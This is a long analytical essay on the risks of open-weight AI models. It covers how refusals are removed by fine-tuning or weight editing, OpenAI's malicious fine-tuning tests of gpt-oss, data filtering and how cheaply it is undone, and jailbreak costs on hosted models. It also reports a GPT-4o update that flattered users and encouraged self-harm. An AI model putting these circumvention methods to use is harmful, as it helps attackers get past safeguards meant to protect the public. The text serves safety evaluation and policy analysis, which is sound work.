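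The Qwen results also suggest that, if an attacker can strip any of these models, the risk depends on the stripped model's score rather than the gap. Between 7 billion and 72 billion weights, that score rises only from 0.74 to 0.77, and the gap widens mainly because the larger originals refuse more. A developer could therefore narrow the gap by releasing a model that refuses less, without making anyone safer. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen has almost no gap, but once stripped it scores 0.53, the same as the 8-billion-weight Llama, whose gap is among the largest in its family.

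The gap still shows that testing only the original models can mislead developers. Four of the five original Llamas score 0.03 or less, so these tests would show almost no increase in danger with size, while the score of the stripped models doubles with size. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that, for this reason, a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

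People can also remove refusals without meaning to. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 examples with only safe answers, many of which were refusals. The 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with almost none of the biology requests before this training and 74% after it, about the same as after the harmful training. A company that customises a model could therefore accidentally publish one with its safeguards removed.

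### Whether the score tracks real harm

A multiple-choice test measures whether a model recognises a correct fact, but a person planning an attack needs a working plan, help when something fails, and warnings about mistakes they haven't noticed. The toolkit's researchers say a direct test of such help would need realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. They say they know of no such test and that publishing one could be dangerous. Their grader checks whether a reply complies but not whether it is accurate, so a model that confidently gives wrong instructions could score well.

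Guessing inflates the scores of weak models. Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right, so a model that guessed and complied with every request would score 0.25. The usual correction subtracts 25% from the accuracy and divides the result by 75%. This lowers the smallest Llama's accuracy in biology from 57% to 43% and the largest one's from 85% to 80%. The smallest model still appears to have more than half the biology knowledge of the largest, which is 400 times its size.

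The difference in practical help is probably much larger than that. Suppose a project depends on 20 facts, a model gets each one right as often as it did on the test, and the user can't spot errors. The largest Llama would get all 20 right about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰), and the smallest about once in 76,000 attempts (0.57²⁰). These figures exaggerate the difference because real users can check some answers elsewhere, but they show how a modest lead on a test can become a large one on a long task. They also suggest that a score of 0.68 can overstate how much even the largest model would help a novice.

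Fine-tuning also does some damage that the multiple-choice test doesn't detect. Each model answered 100 trivia questions, and another AI graded the answers. After training on the 51 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score fell from 93% to 70%, although its accuracy on the hazardous questions did not change. The largest Llama lost only 5 points. An attacker can avoid most of this loss by editing the weights directly. After that edit, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 92% on trivia and complied with 98% of the biology requests, compared with 73% after fine-tuning.

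So models stripped of their safeguards keep nearly all their abilities, at least on short questions. There is less evidence about long tasks, in which small losses can compound. The measured scores may also be too low. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, says that the small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do, and that the toolkit includes only two ways of removing safeguards.

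### Fine-tuning on a provider's servers

The $0.20 conversion of GPT-3.5 Turbo is evidence that hosted models have the same weakness, and Qiusi Zhan and colleagues later removed GPT-4's refusals through its fine-tuning service as well. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts this but says that removal is far cheaper when the weights are public. The early prices don't support that claim, since converting the open-weight model cost $200, a thousand times as much. If conversion cost alone determined risk, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have been the more dangerous of the two models.

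The better reply is that a provider still controls a hosted model after the conversion. Qi and colleagues never had the weights of the model they altered. It stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor its use, close the account or delete the model. A provider can also screen customers' training data, although the experiment with 50 safe examples suggests that a search for harmful content would miss some of the data that weakens refusals. The provider would do better to test each fine-tuned model before the customer can use it, and to keep running classifiers on its answers. Anthropic already screens requests to its hosted models and can shut down accounts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

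These defences can hinder a long project even if they are fairly weak. If a provider finds and deletes 30% of the remaining stripped models each month, an attacker whose project takes three months has a 34% chance (0.7³) of finishing before losing the model, compared with 100% for an attacker who has downloaded one. For a request that takes an afternoon, the two attackers' chances are almost equal. A provider that sells fine-tuning without monitoring it gives up most of this protection.

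### Weights cannot be recalled

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can release a safer version, but anyone with the old files can go on using them. If each release has a 5% chance of proving much more dangerous than the tests suggested, a developer that makes ten releases has about a 40% chance of at least one such mistake (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The risk from that mistake lasts for as long as the model is useful to attackers, whereas with a hosted model it lasts only until the developer notices and acts.

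However, a model without safeguards may become less dangerous over time, even if it remains available permanently. Copies of Llama 2 with the safeguards removed will probably be available for decades, but few attackers would choose one now that much better models are free. How fast the danger fades depends on the subject. A model that can exploit a software flaw becomes less useful once the company fixes the flaw and its customers install the update. Knowledge of how to make a toxin doesn't go out of date in the same way, so an irreversible release is more worrying for biology than for hacking.

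Many users want open weights because nobody can recall them. Vonk, who usually recommends running models locally, likes that no company can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. A law or technical mechanism that let developers disable dangerous copies would also let them disable harmless ones.

### Motive, money and missing steps

The argument from cheap conversion is stronger here than in the earlier cases, because a model stripped of its safeguards keeps its abilities and nobody can take it back. It is less clear how many people who want to do serious harm use such models. The 13 million downloads are the toolmaker's own count, and they include repeat downloads and downloads by researchers and by people who want a chatbot that will write violent fiction. If one download in 10,000 went to someone planning a serious attack, there would be 1,300 such downloads, but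 at one in a million there would be 13. Nobody has published data that would show which rate is closer to the truth.

The cost of running the largest models is also still an obstacle. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which costs about $2 per processor per hour, judging by Anthropic's figures. If eight processors were enough, a month of continuous use would cost about $11,500, more than twice what Anthropic spent on removing the refusals. An attacker could instead rent processors for a few hours at a time or buy access to a copy whose refusals someone else has removed. Small models run on ordinary computers, which avoids this expense, but they contain less knowledge.

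The most contested premise is that the model stripped of its safeguards is dangerous enough to matter. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, wrote in early October 2026 that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, although he considered the model about as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview. Later that month, companies disclosed a wave of critical software flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points to an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A real attacker would still have to set up such a site and get people to visit it.

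He is right about the missing steps, but a few quiet weeks are weak evidence of safety, since serious attacks can take months to prepare and victims may not notice them immediately. The October disclosures are also weak evidence of danger, because defenders and attackers both look for flaws, and a disclosed flaw doesn't show whether anyone used an open-weight model to find it.

Finally, the marginal risk of a stripped model depends on which other models attackers can already get.

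## Testing the worst version before release: OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It trained versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with its hosted models and with open-weight models already available for download. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that Sam Altman said in July 2025 that the release needed more safety tests. The models came out on 5 August.

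OpenAI had to run the tests before releasing gpt-oss because it could not undo the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts gpt-oss with an April 2025 update to the hosted GPT-4o. Outsiders found that the update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

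### An attacker with millions of dollars

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe how they ran the test at OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker would alter the model first.

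Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That limit seems to depend more on skill than on money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours. This would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour, roughly the price Anthropic's figures imply for GLM-5.3. Some seven-figure budgets would cover that, though data, salaries and failed experiments would add a great deal.

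The team acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's own training software, which few real attackers could match. It first used reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests, until the model refused almost none of them. The model's scores on general science questions stayed about the same. The team then trained one copy further in biology, using public and internal datasets along with web searches. It trained another copy further in hacking, using 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

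An attacker could have even more resources than this one. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, mentions a case that OpenAI treated as out of scope, in which a biology start-up does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. This matters because the start-up would pay for the expensive part of the conversion without meaning any harm, and a malicious user would only have to remove any remaining refusals.

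### Helpful-only models

The first stage of the training produced a *helpful-only model*, which is trained to answer every request. Evaluators need such models because refusals can lower a test score just as wrong answers do, hiding what a model can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in two of its biology tests.

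Suppose a model refuses 60% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right. It scores 28% if the evaluator counts refusals as errors and 70% if the evaluator ignores them. The 70% may be too high if the model refused the harder questions. A helpful-only version answers all of them, so the evaluator can measure its accuracy on the full set.

Safety frameworks have used these models for some time. Under Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, testers were to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and therefore to test models without safety training that could obscure their abilities. OpenAI made a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, a hosted product it released in July 2025. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI also gave outside testers a helpful-only, or "railfree", version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

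A helpful-only version of a hosted model is roughly what attackers would have if every safeguard failed. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, a strong hosted model that OpenAI had released in April 2025, for this purpose. A helpful-only version of an open-weight model is closer to a forecast, because someone will probably make and share one within days of release. It can still understate the danger, since it leaves out anything an attacker might add by further training. Developers also have to guard their helpful-only models carefully, because anyone who stole one could skip the conversion.

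### How the worst version scored

The comparison included three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The table gives the results for the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss. The expert scores come from biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and most of these scores are for a strong expert rather than an average one.

| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
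|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge in biology | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Written questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | About level with all three |
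| Professional hacking challenges | None | Not compared | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | None | Not compared | Both solved none unaided | Not compared |

The written questions show why OpenAI needed to test a converted version. The released gpt-oss scored zero on them because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. The fine-tuned model's one-point lead over o3 on practical knowledge is less meaningful, because o3 came first on that test too in OpenAI's model card, which used a slightly different version of gpt-oss. SecureBio ran four more biology tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

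Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. An attacker could probably get a good part of it with much less than the large budget assumed in the test, because the released model could already browse and refusals are cheap to remove.

The hacking training achieved little. The original model had never refused in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly for reasons unrelated to security, such as wasting time on slow programs or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues also tried better scaffolding and training on successful solutions, but no method added more than four percentage points.

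An attacker could instead keep trying. In the professional challenges, a model got credit if any of 12 attempts succeeded. To estimate what more attempts would do, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α reflects that a model that has failed once is likely to fail again in the same way. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. In an invented example with *p* = 20% and α = 0.4, twelve attempts are equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones (12^0.4), so the chance of success is 45% instead of 93%. Reaching a 75% chance takes nearly 100 attempts, compared with seven if they were independent.

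The fine-tuned gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts to reach 75%. Wallace and colleagues think this might be feasible for a well-funded attacker who searches open-source code in private. Needing that many attempts would deter an attack on a live system, where hundreds of failures could alert the defenders. The same converted model could therefore be useful for the first kind of attack but nearly useless for the second.

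### OpenAI's two questions

OpenAI accepted that it should judge gpt-oss by its converted version. It asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model meets that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It answered no to both questions and released the model.

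OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, so it should be below High too. This inference is sound if OpenAI was right about o3, but o3 was a close case. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the one on errors in published procedures. An outside reviewer recommended leaving that test out of the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a safety signal the other tests did not.

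Outsiders can't check where the threshold lies. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR could recommend only steps that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and OpenAI had the right to approve the published text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

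The phrase "worst case" is also too strong. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, that the hacking set contained no real undiscovered flaws, and that more elaborate scaffolding might have helped. In the model card, OpenAI describes the hacking results as probable lower bounds. Still, this test was much more demanding than counting refusals. Outsiders can also check the answer about rival models more easily, because anyone with the hardware can download and test them.

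### What one release adds

OpenAI's question about rivals comes from a debate prominent in 2024. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that studies of open models should measure marginal risk against both closed models and older tools such as search engines. Under their approach, an assessor starts with a specific threat and works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The assessor then examines the evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the result.

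They found that much of the earlier research had skipped some of these steps. A study might show that a model could explain a dangerous procedure, for example, without checking whether a search engine would have given the same explanation. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, also used marginal risk as its standard in a report on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

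By this standard, OpenAI's comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the scores. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, although an attacker could have fine-tuned Kimi K2 as well.

But models with equal scores may not be equally useful to attackers. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre processor, while DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights and Kimi K2 about a trillion, so both normally need several. At $2 an hour, one processor costs about $1,440 a month, an eighth of the earlier estimate for GLM-5.3. Some attackers could therefore afford to run gpt-oss but not its rivals. Wallace and colleagues mention that models may differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune, but they estimate marginal risk from test scores alone.

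A more basic objection is that small additions add up. Suppose an open-weight model becomes dangerous at a score of 70 on some test, and the best one available scores 50. Developers agree to release a model only if it scores less than 5 points above the best one available. Five of them release models in turn, each adding 4 points, and the best score rises to 54, 58, 62, 66 and then 70. Every developer has followed the rule, and anyone can now download a dangerous model. With a release every two months, this takes ten months.

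A fixed baseline would prevent this. If the limit stayed at 5 points above the original 50, the model at 58 would fail. But if one developer released that model anyway, a second developer would protect hardly anybody by withholding a similar one.

Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI's High threshold is an absolute test, since it doesn't depend on what rivals have released. In the example, a limit of 65, which leaves a 5-point safety buffer, would block the fourth model. But the limit would restrain only the developers who adopted it, and only while they kept it.

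OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a High-capability system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It could plausibly meet these conditions with a hosted model, but it is hard to see how an open-weight model's safeguards could stay more protective once people had removed its refusals.

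### How far behind open-weight models are

The baseline for marginal risk rises as open-weight models improve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (November 2025) that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models and that the gap had shortened. Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

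Epoch AI measured hacking and Raschka used general benchmark scores, so their figures don't show that the gap halved between October and December. GLM-5.3 provides a rough check on the hacking figure. Z.ai launched it four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Lambert considered the two models about equally capable at hacking. The gap is longer if one counts from when a closed model first works inside the company that built it, which can be well before its release.

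Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, defenders who see a closed model become dangerous in some way can expect an open-weight model to do the same some months later. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, found that this closed OpenAI model succeeded in all of the company's individual network-attack challenges. The report concluded that offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though not to fully hardened ones. If the lag in hacking stays at six or seven months, attackers will be able to download a model with similar hacking ability about half a year after GPT-6 Astra's release.

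Whether that is long enough depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose defenders need five months to find the worst flaws in important software, repair them and get customers to install the updates. A six-month lag would let them finish a month early, but a three-month lag would give attackers two months to exploit the remaining flaws. In biology, better screening of DNA orders or new vaccine stocks can take years, so defenders would have to start well before any closed model became dangerous.

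Developers also can't count on models approaching the threshold gradually. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a few months. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model might reach the High threshold in cybersecurity. A developer of open-weight models has more reason to do this, because it can't withdraw a model once it's released.

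The lag also affects which developers can use the marginal-risk argument. Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure, so Amazon could argue that Ergo adds little to what attackers can already download, if its abilities in biology and hacking follow the general scores. Mistral could say the same of its open-weight Large 4 if that model also trails Kimi. Moonshot AI has a weaker version of this argument for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because no open-weight model was ahead of it. To justify the release on safety grounds, Moonshot would need to show that a version without refusals, and with extra training in biology and hacking, would still not be dangerous.

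Fewer developers will be able to show this as models improve. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High capability, and that continuing to release models safely would probably require new methods.

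## Models trained without the dangerous knowledge

One possible method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge stays in the model's weights. If a model never learned a dangerous subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help anyone make one even if it never refuses.

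### A filter for biology

The post summarises the best-known test of this idea. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text with documents related to biological threats removed. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for terms from a list that another AI compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need a second check. A small classifier then identifies which of the rest are really about the subject. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

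In the main stage of training, the team used a cruder version of the filter, which dropped every document that the keyword search flagged, 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier for only one of the filtered models, and only in the last 50 billion tokens, where it restored nearly half of the flagged documents. The cruder filter must have removed a lot of harmless biology, but the team saw no loss of unrelated ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

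To measure what the models knew about biological threats, the team used the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test in FAR.AI's toolkit. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so the team removed the ones that other models could guess from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version.

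The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those other methods but did not restore the filtered knowledge. Customising a filtered model for harmless work is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident, as it can with a model that relies on refusals.

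### Cheap computing and expensive data

O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing. Removing the refusals of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times the size, cost $200 in 2023.

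The main obstacle may be getting good training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get a lot of expert help. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble than WMDP, which is a fairly harmless stand-in. But the money spent on WMDP also paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and for material on chemistry and hacking. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the results of training on it.

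If the data cost $50,000 and the computing $50, cheaper processors would barely reduce the cost of conversion. But only one person has to pay that cost if they publish the converted model, as with a model stripped of its refusals.

Someone who can pick out the right papers on a dangerous subject already has much of the expertise the model would provide. A novice would gain far more from the retrained model but can't assemble the data. Filtering therefore seems most useful against novices, as long as no expert assembles the data for them.

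Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, and trained some without any viral proteins. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are freely available, restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, the computing cost $47 to $79.

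That was three to six times the computing needed for a model about a fifth of the size. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, retraining a model with 300 billion weights would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. This might deter a hobbyist, but it is a small expense for a group that also has to pay for a laboratory.

### How much counts as recovery

The figure of 300 million tokens is specific to one experiment. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about a billion weights. After fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different subjects, model sizes and tests. But the numbers differ by a factor of 3,000, so a developer can't assume its own filter will withstand as much fine-tuning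 as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried adding occasional training steps that push the model away from medical text. This raised the amount of fine-tuning needed twentyfold, to about 2.1 million tokens. They note that this is still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried a related idea, training their models on false information about biological threats, but it gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

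Rathi and Radford (2026) report a much more impressive result in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30. An attacker doesn't have to make up the factor of 7,000, because it describes training on general web text, of which only a small part is medical. The attacker can fine-tune on the missing subject alone.

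### Looking up what the model never learned

The main gap in the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. The researchers had an AI write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A model with a search tool could find a passage and use it too.

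*Circuit breaking* is a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject. In the team's tests, filtered models with circuit breaking failed even when the answer was in the prompt. But no combination of defences worked once the team had both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, in which someone has to combine many papers, notice where they disagree and work out why a step failed. Filtering does not affect a model's general reasoning, and a model that reasons well and can consult the right papers could help a novice considerably. The 6.9-billion-weight models in the study were too weak to show how large that help would be.

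For hosted models, this gap can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a restricted library only for trusted users who need it.

### The cheapest route

In 2026 Kuo, Smith and Yadav, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that cheaper means than fine-tuning could defeat safeguards built to withstand it, because the harmful knowledge was still in the models. Those safeguards did not rely on filtering, but the result matters for any claim about conversion cost. An attacker can choose among all the available routes, so if they cost c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, then:

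conversion cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose a developer tests three conversion routes and finds that they cost $50,000, $8,000 and $900. The conversion then costs at most $900. An untested fourth route might cost only $20, but the cost can't rise above $900 unless somebody closes the $900 route. A measured cost is therefore only an upper bound, so testing can show that a conversion is cheap but can't prove that it is expensive. Maiwald and colleagues accept this about their own figures, since they tested only one kind of attack and think cheaper ones are plausible.

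This favours people who use the argument from cheap conversion, because evidence for their premise is much easier to get than evidence against it. It also means that a developer shouldn't base a safety case on the resources needed for the attack it happened to try. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make undoing them take a lot of effort.

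An attacker can also start from an unfiltered model. If restoring a filtered model's knowledge costs $50,000 but an equally capable unfiltered model is available, the attacker can remove the unfiltered model's refusals for a few thousand dollars or less. Filtering adds little protection unless the filtered model is more capable than the unfiltered ones or other developers filter too.

### When an AI does the engineering

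Fine-tuning also takes skill, which some attackers may currently lack, as Maiwald and colleagues mention. This barrier is probably shrinking quickly. Setting up a training run is ordinary software engineering, and companies do it every day for harmless reasons. A coding agent can do much of the work, and its provider would have trouble telling a malicious customer from a legitimate one without seeing the training data.

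AI assistance may help less with the data. Someone who asks a hosted model to sort papers on biological threats by usefulness is more likely to set off its safeguards. An open-weight model that doesn't refuse such requests could sort the papers only if it already contained a good deal of knowledge about the subject. An attacker who has such a model has little need to retrain a filtered one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of novices can run the fine-tuning by themselves, 60% can do it with a coding agent, and 5% can get suitable data. If access to data is independent of the ability to fine-tune, the agent raises the share who succeed from 0.1% to 3%, a thirtyfold increase. That share can't go above 5% until the data also becomes easier to get. Researchers did the fine-tuning in all of these studies, so the studies don't show how well a novice with an agent would do.

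### Filtering at the frontier

Rathi and Radford write that most developers of the most advanced models use basic data filtering for safety. However, these developers have published little evidence that it works against an attacker. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the developers that had mentioned filtering by 2025 gave precise details of what they removed or how they evaluated the result. Casper and colleagues think the success of filtering may depend on how a developer does it, and they cite a finding by Wallace and colleagues that the filtering used for gpt-oss was ineffective.

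Anthropic has published one experiment, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a medium-sized model's training data. Filtering lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gets 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over chance, with no significant loss on harmless tasks. The effect was modest, on a model that knew little to begin with, and Chen and colleagues left testing the model's resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

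Not every recent model has a filter for dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and unnecessary personal data from the training text and leaves detecting individual harms to future training.

Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and they leave open whether it can separate abilities as closely linked as attacking and defending computer systems. A model has to recognise a security flaw to repair it, so removing knowledge of these flaws would also make the model worse at writing secure software. Filtering is more promising for biology, which is also where an irreversible release is most worrying.

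Filtering training data probably does less to change a model's aims than to limit its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive people, in the hope of reducing misalignment, but they haven't tested this.

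Filtering also withholds dangerous knowledge from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. Training a second, unfiltered model for them would be extremely expensive at the frontier. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to get both models from one training run. They add a small module to the model for each dangerous subject and arrange the training so that knowledge of the subject collects mostly there. Deleting the virology module then leaves a model that performs much like one trained without virology. With four modules, a developer can make 16 versions of the model by choosing which modules to delete.

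In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, the method worked about as well as filtering, and it held up about as well against a small amount of fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the knowledge. If the method works at larger sizes, a developer could publish the weights without the dangerous modules and keep the complete model on its own servers, for vetted users only. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

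## How much it costs to jailbreak a hosted model

Keeping a complete model on its developer's servers keeps its dangerous knowledge from attackers only as long as the safeguards hold. An attacker usually needs a jailbreak to get past them. Researchers have measured how much expert time and money jailbreaks take and how much ability the model loses when jailbroken, and the results vary widely between models.

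### Ten minutes or seven hours

Testers at AISI pose as attackers and record how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI counts a jailbreak as found once the model complies with a high share of the requests its developer trained it to refuse. By December 2025, the testers had found one for every system they tested, but the time needed varied greatly.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
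|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, two subjects | 10 minutes for a non-biological subject | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Open-weight model and well-defended hosted model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the 10-minute attack was already public and worked on 98% of requests. The testers had to invent the seven-hour attack, which worked on 89%.

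Xander Davies of AISI attributes most of these differences to how much companies invest in safeguards. He writes in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that companies have concentrated on a narrow set of biological requests, so a model can be hard to jailbreak on those requests and easy to jailbreak on others. More capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

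Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts. It also warns that a model can comply with a request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice can't use.

### A price in dollars

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal attack, defined as one that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each of four hosted models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 were universal on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. When experts assembled the attacks, 385 of 500 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

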